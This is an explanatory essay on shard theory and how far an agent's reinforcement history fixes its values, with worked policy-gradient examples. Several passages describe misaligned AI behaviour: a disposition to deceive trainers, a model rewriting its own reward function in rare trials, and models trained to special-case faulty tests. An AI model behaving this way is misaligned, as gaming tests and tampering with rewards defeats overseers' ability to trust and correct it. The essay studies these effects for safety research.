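# Shard theory and the claim that an agent's reinforcement history fixes its values

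## What shard theory claims and what path dependence means

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system comes to have values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in a series of essays in 2022. Their main essay concerns people, but they meant the account to cover artificial agents as well, because they think both learn in much the same way. In their view, an agent's past rewards produce its values, and the result depends on which rewards it received, in which situations, and what it was doing and thinking just before. If they are right, two agents with the same reward rule but different pasts can end up wanting different things.

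The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and feedback. A reward is a number (in an animal, a signal in the brain) that follows an action and makes the system more or less likely to act that way again. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into what it does. A training run is the whole process, from starting network to finished one, in which the agent acts and receives rewards while a learning algorithm adjusts its policy, often millions of times.

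### The juice shard

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby. Inborn circuitry in her brain triggers a reward when she tastes sugar. When she gets some juice into her mouth, more or less by accident, the reward strengthens the computations that were running just beforehand, such as the ones that picked out the bottle and moved her arm towards it. The next time she sees a similar bottle, she is a little more likely to reach for it. After enough repetitions she has a "juice shard", which pushes her towards drinking juice in situations like those where she has drunk it before and does little the rest of the time. She will also acquire shards for playing with toys and for getting adults' attention. As these shards switch on and off, she may swing back and forth between an interesting adult and the bottle, which would be odd for someone with one fixed ranking of outcomes.

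A shard is a learned computation that past reinforcement has formed and that influences decisions in certain contexts. These contexts can be more complex than simple sights and tastes. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of the main essay, gives the example of a person who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and an influence in favour of friendship grows out of them. The theory's account of human values depends on the assumptions that the cortex starts out close to random, that the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input, and that it also learns from reward.

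The concept of a shard is still vague. At the end of 2022, nobody had a precise definition of one or a procedure for finding one inside a given network. When Daniel Filan asked Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) whether a single shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope declined to take a view because he saw no evidence that favoured one picture over another. Experimenters who cannot identify a shard inside a network have to infer it from behaviour, which limits how directly they can test the theory.

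Pope told Filan that reward is "the chisel that shapes" a trained system's values, and is not itself what the system values. The baby's reward circuit responds to sugar, but she comes to want juice, and perhaps also the bottle or visits from the adult who brings it. Each of these is a proxy goal, something that accompanied reward in training and that the agent came to pursue for its own sake. David Udell, in *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview on which Pope and Turner both gave feedback, predicts that a simple agent will pick up many proxies at once. Anything the agent can represent that brought a little extra reward during training gains some influence over its behaviour. Udell contrasts this with two other views, in which the agent's goal is either one proxy picked more or less at random or reward itself.

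An agent's reinforcement history is the sequence of situations, actions, computations and rewards that it went through in training. It includes more than what Udell calls a reinforcement schedule, which pairs states of the world with rewards. The developers choose the schedule, but the history also depends on the agent, because its actions affect what it sees next and therefore which rewards it can receive. For example, a baby who never happens to grab a bottle of juice is never rewarded for drinking it, even if her reward circuit would have responded to the juice. Two training runs with the same schedule can therefore have quite different histories. Any theory that explains an agent's values by its history is a reinforcement-history account, and shard theory is the main example.

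### How much is supposed to depend on history

In December 2022 a researcher outside the pair's group, Team Shard, summarised the programme in nine theses and warned that the list probably misstated the group's beliefs in a few places. Two of the theses concern an agent's reinforcement history.

Thesis 6 is that value formation is very path dependent and relatively architecture independent, meaning that an agent's final values depend heavily on its route through training and much less on the design of its network. So a large enough transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a large enough convolutional network (a design developed for images) should arrive at qualitatively similar values if both get the same data in the same order. Thesis 7 is that people can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule.

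Some dependence on history is undisputed. An agent might keep a table of how much reward it expects from each action, start with very low expectations for all of them, and always pick the action with the highest entry. In an environment without randomness, once the agent finds a route that yields any reward, the entries for that route rise above the rest. The agent then repeats that route forever, even if a far better one is right next to it. But this agent hardly explores, and better exploration would fix the problem. Thesis 6 is the stronger claim that path dependence should be large under almost all current reinforcement learning methods, including most policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions in proportion to how much better than a baseline they scored.

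Thesis 7 does not follow from thesis 6, and in one respect the two are in tension. An agent's values could depend on its history chaotically, with tiny accidents early in training changing them in ways nobody could foresee. Small transformers that learn modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) show a mild case of this. They solve the task with a handful of internal frequencies, which vary with the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run) even when the data and all other settings stay the same. This kind of sensitivity is of no use to anyone who wants to steer the result. For both theses to hold, values must respond strongly to the rewards that developers choose and only weakly to accident.

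Thesis 7 closely matches what the theory's proponents have written, at least as an ambition. Udell describes the programme's goal as being able to predict specific values from a given schedule before training starts, and Turner has sketched a training curriculum meant to produce an AI that reliably cares about diamonds. Neither claimed to have done it, and Udell wrote that, going by the usual odds, the attempt would probably fail.

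Thesis 6 fits less well. Udell's overview uses "path-dependent" only to describe the control that agents have over the rewards they later encounter, which is narrower than a claim about values in general. Pope's position fits the thesis even less. On AXRP, Filan presented him with a pessimistic reading of the theory, in which values depend on which abstractions a learner happens to develop and when, so nobody can predict the outcome. Pope rejected this, and in an addendum to the transcript he wrote that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". He also argued that human values are robust, since people blind from birth have much the same morality as sighted people despite very different experience, and people who have lived since early infancy with one hemisphere of the brain behave much like everyone else.

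Pope's evidence for the addendum was a study in which researchers trained image classifiers of several architectures and found that they learned the images in very similar orders. This is decent support for the architecture half of thesis 6, and it counts against the idea that training depends heavily on small accidents. It is less informative about the path half. The researchers observed the order in which networks learn by default and, on Pope's description, did not impose a different order to see whether the result changed. A classifier that labels photographs also has no rewards to seek and no influence on what it sees next. One can therefore agree with Pope that training is stable and still expect a deliberately different curriculum to produce a different agent.

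Pope does defend the claim that values reflect the rewards a person has received and the actions that came before them. When he explained this to Filan, he spoke of the distribution of those rewards, and a distribution has no order. "Very path dependent" is therefore best read as an outsider's stronger version of the theory. Pope clearly holds the milder version, that the content of the history shapes the values. The theory's founders have been less definite than the thesis suggests about whether the order matters as well.

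### What path dependence is

Most of this discussion uses the definition from Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), which calls training path dependent to the extent that the trained network's behaviour changes with the details of how it was trained and how its learning unfolded. Hebbar and Hubinger are most interested in behaviour off-distribution, in situations unlike those of training. Two networks can score equally well on everything they practised and still behave differently in new situations. These are also the situations that reveal a proxy goal. As long as juice always comes in the same bottle, nobody can tell whether the baby wants the juice or the bottle.

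Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate path dependence with diagrams of features that a network might learn. In one, training can end with feature C or feature D, but not both. C might be a disposition to accept correction, and D a disposition to deceive the people doing the training. If feature A appears early, it promotes C, and feature B does the same for D. A small influence at the start that makes A appear before B therefore determines the outcome, which an observer can already see late in training. In another diagram, the run looks the same until near the end, when a new component E appears and destroys both C and D. Someone who observed C in the middle of that run would have wrongly concluded that it was permanent.

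If path dependence is extremely high, circuits that form early (a circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job) are never deleted, and the finished network still uses them for the parts of the task they first solved. If it is extremely low, the order of learning makes no difference, late training often replaces clumsy early circuits entirely, and similar runs all reach the same result. Hebbar and Hubinger did not claim to know which extreme is closer to the truth, and they expected the answer to vary with the task and the architecture. They also admitted that "path dependence" covers several separate properties, which they grouped on an unproven guess that the properties tend to occur together.

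Two questions make the idea easier to test. How well do a model's properties midway through training predict those of the final model? And how well does the result of one training run predict the result of another with slightly different settings?

The middle of a training run may or may not predict its end, and one run may or may not predict a neighbouring run. Putting these two kinds of predictability on a single scale, where strong path dependence means more of the first and less of the second, assumes that they trade off against each other. Hebbar and Hubinger noticed this assumption and left open whether it holds. Nothing rules out the other combinations. Values might settle early and in the same way every time, so that both predictions succeed, or they might stay in flux until late in training and then differ between runs, so that both fail. Theses 6 and 7 together suggest a more specific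 pattern, in which the mid-training agent predicts the final one, and runs predict each other only if they share a schedule. Repeating one schedule with new random seeds would miss the difference between schedules, which is the part of this pattern that matters most to shard theory.

Someone who believes that path dependence is low can treat training as selection from a fixed prior over solutions. Each possible trained network has a weight before training begins, which might be larger for simpler networks, for example. The data rule out the networks that perform badly, and training in effect picks from the rest according to their weight, so explaining the result doesn't require knowing the route training took. One candidate is the circuit prior, under which one would guess that training finds whichever of two networks has fewer parts and connections. Someone who believes that path dependence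 is high has to work out which circuits form in the first tenth of training, then which form next given those, and so on to the end. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) treats both views as plausible on the evidence of the time and works through the consequences of each separately.

### What the history account has to show

Three things have to be true for an agent's reinforcement history to fix its values rather than just leave traces. First, reward has to strengthen the computation that led to it, so that a baby who reached for the bottle because she recognised it learns something different from one who was merely waving her arm. Second, what an agent learns early has to constrain what it learns later. Third, the result has to last until the end of training.

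If the claim about reward were the only true one, an agent's values would reflect everything its training had reinforced, but a trainer could shuffle the order of the lessons and get the same agent. Order matters because early learning constrains later learning. There is some direct evidence for this constraint. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on tasks one after another and found that goals learnt early can persist and influence later ones. Whether early values survive is a separate question, because a component like E could wipe out in the last phase of training what the early phases had built. Shard theory also allows for large changes late in learning. It holds that a first dose of cocaine delivers so large a reward that it can build a strong new shard, active in an unusually wide range of situations, in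 an adult whose values had looked settled for years.

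## How a reward strengthens the computation that earned it

The claim that an agent's reinforcement history fixes its values depends first on reward strengthening the computation that led to it. Whether this happens depends on credit assignment, the way a learning algorithm selects which of the computations before a reward to strengthen or weaken. If credit went to the wrong computations, or to all of them equally, we could infer little from an agent's values about what it was thinking when its rewards arrived.

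### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that textbooks confuse what reward does to an agent with what the agent wants when they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal. In his example, when you eat pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as the thought that the shop was near. It strengthens a thought about reward only if you were having one. If you had gone in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, you would come out slightly more inclined to care about reward itself.

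Turner also gave a machine version. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot later works out that the button updates it. Turner saw no reason for the robot to seize the button, because training has strengthened its computations for recognising and picking up trash, and none of these would lead it to press buttons. A robot that understood its situation might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care less about trash.

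He concluded that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and that people should read a reward function as a schedule that determines which computations grow stronger, rather than as a statement of how good each outcome is.

The first conclusion concerns only "reward optimizers" in Turner's narrow sense, agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A coding model that writes the expected test answers straight into its program scores well in an unintended way, but the score may not be its goal. Turner later stressed this distinction because readers took the frequent cheating of language models as a refutation of his essay.

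Turner rejected the objection that training selects for reward and so should produce agents that seek it. He replied that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly do not pursue it. He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects equally for any proxy goal that always accompanies it, such as seeking red things in a maze where reaching the only red object earns the reward.

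A commenter on the essay objected, with good reason, that reward and task completion differ in practice because no reward signal is perfect, and that wherever they differ, a policy that aims at reward scores higher. That alone is a reason to expect gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps towards better scores) to find such a policy. The commenter added that Turner's reasoning, applied to GPT-3, would suggest that a language model that starts out tracking only word statistics could never come to represent what words mean. Turner replied that a better score explains why training should favour an outcome, but not the causal steps by which training would reach it.

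In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so it has no thoughts of seeking reward for training to strengthen. This argument is weaker for modern language models, which have read a great deal about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner conceded that he had not understood this, and he now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He says he would be proved wrong by a system that, without being told to maximise reward, tries to influence the reward signal itself and picks reward over finishing the task in more than 70% of clear choices between the two. As evidence for his view, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers nudged Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only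 8 of 33,000 trials. But that experiment covers only tampering with the reward mechanism, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has data on subtler kinds of reward-seeking.

Writers also disagree about how many algorithms the argument covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question responding to the essay, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which learn what to do directly, without building a model of the world to plan with.

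The dispute over reward-seeking matters less to the history account than it might seem. If an agent came to want reward because training had strengthened its thoughts about reward, that desire would still come from its reinforcement history. The history account does depend on the claim about mechanism, which Turner also revised. The original essay held that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he changed this to the more cautious claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The update rule gives a reason for this caution.

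### The policy gradient update

The basic rule for one action and one reward is

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is all the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the change that the update makes to them. The agent took action a in situation s, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the network, with its current weights, gives to that action in that situation. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(a | s) has one entry for each weight, which is how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight went up a little. R is the reward that followed (in longer tasks, the total reward from that point on), and b is the baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the agent would have got on average. The step size α is a small positive number that sets how far the weights move. When the reward is below the baseline, R − b is negative and the update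 makes the action less likely.

Turner's point about goals follows quite directly, because R appears only as a multiplier in the update. The agent need not observe R, represent it or know that it exists, and an update can make an action more likely without giving the agent any attitude toward R.

The formula raises the probability of an action, and it affects the underlying computations only through the gradient. The change to a connection's weight depends on how active that connection's input was. If part of the network was silent when the agent acted, the weights on its outgoing connections don't change. In this sense, an update builds on the computations that were running at the time.

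A reward can strengthen a computation that was active but contributed little to the rewarded action. Suppose the baby's urge to reach is the sum of two signals. A bottle detector is active at level 1 and has weight 2, so it contributes 2. A detector for bright colours is active at level 3 and has weight 0.1, so it contributes 0.3. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the activity of its detector, so an update that adds 0.1 to the bottle weight adds 0.3 to the colour weight. The contributions are now 2.1 and 1.2, so the colour detector gained most of the new influence even though the bottle detector was responsible for most of the reach.

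In a footnote to his essay, Turner explains that "reward reinforces existing thoughts" is a claim about how updates depend on the current weights, and that he expects updates to follow concepts the agent already has. For example, someone who has learned to run from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. That seems plausible, but it is a looser relation than strengthening the computation that earned the reward. The relation is even looser if the network is one tightly connected circuit, because each reward then slightly changes the probability of everything the agent might do.

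### Two lines of reasoning with the same reward

Even if credit always went to the right computation, the effect of a reward would depend on the baseline. Suppose a model can solve a problem using either of two lines of reasoning. It uses line A 90% of the time and line B 10%, and both always earn a reward of 1. Each line has a score, and the gap between the scores determines the odds that the model uses one line rather than the other.

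With a baseline of zero, the update widens the gap in A's favour by 0.2 times the step size when the model uses A, and shrinks it by 1.8 times the step size when the model uses B. B's update is nine times larger because B was the less likely choice, and the log-probability of an unlikely choice has more room to rise. Each success therefore strengthens the line that produced it, as in the slogan, but the expected change in the gap is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, so on average the rewards don't shift the model toward either line.

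Individual runs still drift. With a step size of 1, one use of A raises its probability from 90% to about 92%, while one use of B lowers A's probability from 90% to about 60%. Nothing returns the model to its starting probabilities, and once one line is far ahead, the model mostly samples that line from then on. Chance can therefore determine which line dominates for a very long time, even though the reward function rewards both equally.

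How firmly luck settles the outcome depends on the algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures steps by how much they change the policy's behaviour, the first draw can settle it for good. In this example, each update raises the score of the line just used by the reward divided by that line's probability. If the first draw is B, its score rises by 1/0.1 = 10, and A falls from 90% to less than a tenth of one percent. If the first draw is A, its lead grows so quickly that B will probably never appear. Before the first draw, A has about an 85% chance of being the only line the model ever uses.

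*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with the committal rate, which describes how fast the probability of doing anything else vanishes if the agent samples the same action a forever. If t counts the updates, the committal rate is the largest power κ (strictly, the upper limit of such powers) for which t^κ · (1 − π(a)) stays bounded. In the example, the plain update shrinks the other line's probability roughly as 1/t, so the rate is 1. This is slow enough that the agent is certain to sample the other line again eventually. Under the natural gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially and the rate is infinite.

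If the baseline is 1, the average reward, then R − b is zero whichever line the model uses, and the split stays at 90 to 10 even though both lines earn a reward. With a baseline of 2, the same reward of 1 would make the model less likely to use the line that earned it.

Baselines are in the algorithm mainly to reduce noise, since they leave the expected update unchanged. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that they also affect how quickly a policy commits to one action. It compares baselines set half a unit below and half a unit above the one that minimises noise, which produce equal noise. With the lower baseline, nearly every outcome counted as a success, which reinforced whatever the agent tried first, so policies quickly became almost certain about one action, sometimes an inferior one. With the higher baseline, most outcomes counted as failures, which pushed the agent towards other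 actions, so policies took longer to commit. For the natural policy gradient, even the minimum-noise baseline can leave the agent stuck on an inferior action, while certain larger baselines guarantee that it finds the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* also found that subtracting the policy's expected reward is enough to ensure convergence to the best policy.

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), Turner and Michael Einhorn proposed an update rule that behaves differently. They noted that in many policy gradient methods, one kind of rewarding event can update a network any number of times. A model rewarded for mentioning weddings can keep shifting towards weddings until it writes about little else, a failure known as mode collapse. Their rule compares each reward with what the agent expected from that particular action. Once the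 agent has learned to expect a reward of 1 for A, further rewards of 1 for A cause no update, so a fixed reward moves the policy a fixed distance from where it began. In a simple version of the example, where updates act directly on each line's score, A and B would receive the same total boost and keep their original odds. In tests with real networks the policy did not collapse, but it was unclear what it converged to. A commenter disputed the diagnosis and blamed the way the existing methods estimate expected reward, using a moving average that never settles.

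Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected reward by itself drives policies onto a few of several comparably good outcomes, and that weak exploration is only part of the cause. This fits the arithmetic when rewards are close but unequal. If A earned a reward of 1 and B earned 0.99, a policy would get the highest expected reward by choosing A every time, and the same would be true for any smaller difference.

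The slogan that reward strengthens the computation that earned it therefore fairly describes a single update in which the reward exceeded the baseline, but it is a poor guide to the result of many updates. That result depends on the baseline, the step size and the exact update rule, and when the rewards are equal, luck alone can determine it. When it does, thesis 7 fails, because developers could not have steered the result through the rewards.

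### Training a cheater on honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, August 2025) reports an experiment on whether a model could learn to cheat from training data in which every final answer was honest. People usually assume that a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating by mistake. Turner regards the experiment as a success for his view of reward.

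The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each task asked for a short program and showed some tests for it to pass, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to add a special case that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. The researchers counted any program with such a special case as a hack, and used a second language model to judge which programs had one.

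To produce training data, they gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the task) that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. To keep only honest solutions, they sampled up to ten attempts per problem, filtered out any remaining hacks, and inspected the results by hand, which caught two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 samples, each with a written chain of reasoning followed by an honest program.

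They fine-tuned the model on these samples in two ways. One kept the encouraging system prompt. The other removed it, so that the same reasoning and honest program appeared as a response to a neutral request. They call this second method re-contextualization. It is close to the reverse of inoculation prompting, in which trainers add an instruction to misbehave so that the model does not learn to misbehave without one.

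On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt hacked less than before, as expected after training on honest answers. The model trained with the prompt removed hacked significantly more than the original model, and almost as often as a model trained normally on only hacks. A commenter pointed out that this last comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because the model trained on hacks saw the encouraging prompt throughout training and may mainly have learned to hack when told to.

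The reasoning is probably the cause. Half of the samples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one sample, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a workaround, and then wrote the correct program. The researchers judged seven of ten randomly drawn samples harmless, two suspicious and one borderline.

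The update rule explains why the prompt's presence matters. Fine-tuning on accepted samples amounts to using the policy gradient formula with R − b set to 1 for every sample, and the formula makes larger changes for less likely text, as it did for line B. When the prompt urges the model to pass the tests at any cost, reasoning about how to pass them is likely, so training on it changes little. The same reasoning is unlikely after a neutral request, so the update does more to make it common. Training on the honest programs has the opposite effect, but at GPT-4o-mini's starting rate of hacking, the effect of the reasoning was larger.

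Azarbal and colleagues trained three more OpenAI models on the samples from GPT-4o-mini, again with the prompt removed. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked at high rates to begin with. A model that already thinks about gaming the tests learns little from more reasoning of that sort, and more from the honest endings. Even so, every model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt kept in.

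The experimenters ran this comparison to check for subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so the trait's transfer to other models suggests that something in the readable content caused it. Subliminal learning may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

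The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they were almost certain that this mechanism is not why deployed models cheat. Several commenters asked for a test that trains the model on the programs alone, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be very informative but had not run it. They expected that a milder change, halving the share of samples that mention the tests, would shrink the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

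### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Turner concluded that a trained policy depends on which intermediate computations training reinforces as well as on which outputs it rewards. A commenter replied that this conflates the claim that what a model writes on the way to its answer affects its later behavior with the claim that the internal cause of that writing does. The experiment supports the first claim, but shard theory depends on the second, because a shard is a computation inside the network and not a passage of text.

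The two can differ for the same reason that the colour detector gained more than the bottle detector. Training on a chain of reasoning changes the weights in whatever way most readily makes that text more likely, and this need not involve the computation that originally produced the text. The commenter still thought the claim about causes was probably true to a large extent, but was less confident in it than in the claim about writing.

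The experiment's data give some reason to take the objection seriously. In one published sample, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, and the reasoning ended with a plan to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy a faulty test. The program that followed was a correct maximum function with no special case, so the written plan did not produce it. GPT-4o's hacking also rose when it was trained on samples that GPT-4o-mini had written. None of GPT-4o's own computations had produced that text, so training could not have been strengthening the ones that had.

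It also matters that the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, so no agent changed its behavior in response to a reward. Under ordinary policy gradient training, the model would have generated its own reasoning in response to the neutral prompt, and far less of that reasoning would have been about gaming tests. The experiment shows that when examples are selected only by their final answers, the model still learns from the unchecked reasoning in them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes also leaves the reasoning unchecked, but the experiment does not measure how much difference that makes.

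The result bears on the role of credit assignment in reinforcement history. The two models trained on identical answers, and they diverged because the reasoning related differently to the prompt. The result isn't evidence about the effect of order, because both versions drew on the same samples in a single phase of training and nobody varied what came early or late.

Oliver Daniels, another commenter, similarly objected to the credit Turner was claiming. He wrote that researchers had long discussed agents that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, and that broad claims about shard theory's novelty hid the more interesting scientific question of "how path-dependent is RL, actually". He thought the theory's real contributions were to emphasise path dependence over a bias towards simple solutions, and messy heuristics over tidy goals. To start addressing the question, he suggested taking the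 model that has learned to hack, continuing with standard reinforcement learning that filters out every hack, and checking whether the model still hacks. If hacking is the more complicated way to behave, a strong bias towards simple solutions should gradually eliminate it, whereas under strong path dependence it should persist.

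## Why early learning would constrain later learning

Daniels asked how path-dependent reinforcement learning is. The answer depends partly on whether early learning constrains later learning, which cannot be determined from single updates. People who expect this constraint usually cite the data an agent collects, the way circuits compete for the gradient, or the agent's interest in keeping its existing values. The first two can hold an agent to an early habit even if it understands nothing about its training. An agent needs a good deal of understanding to protect its values, so the third argument applies only to much more capable agents.

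### Agents that produce their own training data

A reinforcement learning agent affects its own training data through its actions, unlike a network that labels photographs. One commenter expected this feedback loop to be the main source of the path dependence that matters for safety. The loop is absent when a language model learns to predict a fixed body of text, but another commenter pointed out that it returns when a model's own written reasoning feeds into what it learns.

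The table-keeping agent described earlier, known as a greedy Q-learner, is the extreme case. After each try, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it received. Suppose it faces two doors. The left door always gives a reward of 1 and the right door always gives 10, but both estimates start at −5, and each try moves the estimate halfway to the reward. If the agent happens to open the left door first, its estimate for that door rises to −2, then −0.5, then 0.25, and on towards 1. The estimate for the right door stays at −5, because only opening that door would correct it and the agent never does.

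Higher starting estimates solve the problem, even with the same doors and rewards. If both estimates start at 20, the first try at the left door lowers its estimate to 10.5, so the agent switches to the right door. After five tries there, the right door's estimate has fallen to about 10.3, just below the left's. The agent then tries the left door once more, which lowers that door's estimate to 5.75. From then on, the agent always opens the right door.

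Greater intelligence would not necessarily help. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, can get stuck in the same way. If it starts out strongly believing that its world punishes everything except sitting in a corner with its sensors off, it will do that and never collect the evidence that would change its mind.

Policy gradient methods are less brittle, because the agent picks actions at random according to their probabilities and rarely rules one out completely. But they learn slowly about anything the agent seldom tries. Take the model that can solve a problem by line of reasoning A or line B, and suppose that B now earns 0.2 more reward than A. With a step size of 1, the policy gradient formula gives B's score an expected push of

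p · (1 − p) · 0.2

where p is the probability that the model uses B. If it uses B half the time, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If it uses B 1% of the time, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The advantage is the same, but the push is 25 times smaller.

A model that uses B 1% of the time needs about 270 average updates to reach 50%. From 0.1%, it needs about 2,500, and from one in a million, about 2.5 million. Real runs are noisier than these averages. If a model uses B 1% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has about an even chance of containing no uses of B, and so no evidence that B is better.

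However, this only delays the switch to B. The expected push towards B is small but never zero, so a long enough training run would reach it, whereas the pessimistic Q-learner never would. Whether early learning fixes the result or only delays a change therefore depends on how long training lasts compared with how rarely the model tries the better strategy. Real training runs are finite, so the model is unlikely to learn a strategy that it would try only once in a billion attempts.

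"Shard Theory in Nine Theses" accepts that poor exploration makes values depend on history, but expects existing techniques to fix many of the worst cases. These include large-scale pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict a great deal of data; imitation of people; and intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent extra reward for things such as trying something unfamiliar. By the same formula, if human demonstrations raised B's starting share from 1% to 20%, the push towards B would be 16 times larger. A bonus of 1 for trying something unfamiliar would make the push about six times larger for as long as B stayed unfamiliar.

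This reply is probably right about accidents, since a model that has seen many demonstrations depends much less on which strategy it happens to try first. But the demonstrations and pretraining data are also part of the model's past, and a strategy that never appeared in them stays rare. The techniques therefore shift some of the influence from the rewards to this earlier data, which weakens the claim that reinforcement history in particular fixes values. They also do nothing about the narrowing that Sinha and colleagues attribute to maximising expected reward itself.

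### Circuits that leave little for others to learn

Early learning can also matter when the data never change, because once one circuit does the job, training does little to build another. Suppose a network is learning to tell whether a picture contains a bottle. It has one detector for the bottle's shape and another for its label, and either would be enough. Each detector outputs 1 when there is a bottle and −1 when there isn't, and the network multiplies each output by its own weight and adds the results. Under the usual training rule, each update raises both weights in proportion to the network's remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to the right answer.

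At the start, both weights are zero, the network performs at chance, and the error is 0.5. Suppose the early pictures show only bottles without labels, and training on them raises the shape detector's weight to 4 and lowers the error to about 0.018. When labelled bottles appear, each update raises the label detector's weight by only a twenty-eighth as much as it would have at the start. With a step size of 1, the label detector now needs about 81,000 updates to reach a weight of 4, whereas it would have needed fewer than 60 without the shape detector.

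Gradient starvation occurs when learning one feature reduces a network's error so much that almost no error is left to drive the learning of others. In the standard demonstration, a network learns to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. If no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns the curved boundary between them. If the experimenters pull the crescents apart until there is a gap of just 0.1, the network relies almost entirely on horizontal position, even though a curved boundary would separate the two groups by a much wider margin.

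The crescents example does not show that order matters, though. The network saw all the points from the start and relied on the feature that was easier to learn, and other runs on the same points would probably do the same. Starvation produces path dependence only when something other than ease, such as the trainer's curriculum, determines which feature the network learns first. In the bottle example, the label detector was starved because the unlabelled bottles came early.

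Even then, the early lead may not last. Many training setups include weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. With weight decay, the bottle example has a single best solution, in which the two detectors have equal weights. Training will approach that solution from any starting point, so the shape detector's head start eventually disappears. This is guaranteed only because the example is so simple. A deep network can have many good solutions that training cannot easily move between, so we can't infer from the bottle example whether a head start would disappear there.

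In reinforcement learning, the difference between the reward and the baseline, R − b, serves as the error. Once an agent reliably earns the reward it expects, R − b stays close to zero, so trying another way of earning the same reward barely strengthens it. But if the alternative earns more, R − b is positive whenever the agent tries it. The near-zero error therefore protects an early shard only against rivals that earn no more reward.

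Reinforcement learning researchers have also found a more damaging effect, which they call primacy bias. An agent that trains too hard on its first experiences can lose much of its ability to learn from later ones. In one experiment, an agent was learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The researchers updated it 100,000 times on only its first 100 steps of experience, then resumed normal training. The agent failed to recover after hundreds of thousands of further steps.

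The same researchers checked whether the failing agents were collecting bad data. They gave an overtrained agent's experience to a fresh network, which learned from it quite well, so the damage was in the agent's own network. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience greatly reduced the problem.

This is good evidence that early training can impair later learning, but it is weaker evidence for shard theory. The amount of early training was extreme, and its lasting effect was a failure to learn. Shard theory requires the content of early learning to last, so that an agent that first learned to want juice still wants it while becoming competent at other things. An agent's inability to learn to run doesn't show that it still wants anything in particular.

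### Values that protect themselves

Shard theorists also argue that an agent's existing values affect which values are reinforced later. They expect some shards to be more agentic than others, meaning that they pursue a goal strategically across many situations instead of only reacting to a few. For example, a person's "be healthy" shard might steer them down a street with no sweet shop. Their candy shard then doesn't activate, so they don't eat the candy that would have strengthened it, while the health shard is reinforced further. Over time, the agentic shards should come to control most of what the agent does.

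The nine-theses summary uses a toy model to illustrate how early learning could constrain later learning. Shards have scores that determine how likely the agent is to follow each one's advice. If two shards, one of them agentic, have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises the agentic shard's score by 3 and leaves the other's unchanged, the agent follows the other shard about 5% of the time. With a lead of 5, this falls below 1%.

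In the toy model the two shards compete in every situation, but real shards are supposed to be active only in some. A shard that stays inactive gains no strength but loses little, because updates mostly leave inactive parts of a network unchanged. Avoidance may therefore preserve a rival shard, unless something like weight decay slowly erases it. Someone who has avoided sweet shops for ten years, for example, may still find it hard to leave one without buying anything. The researcher who set out the nine theses was also unsure whether agentic shards would defeat the others or merge with them. Another commenter complained that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how one becomes the other.

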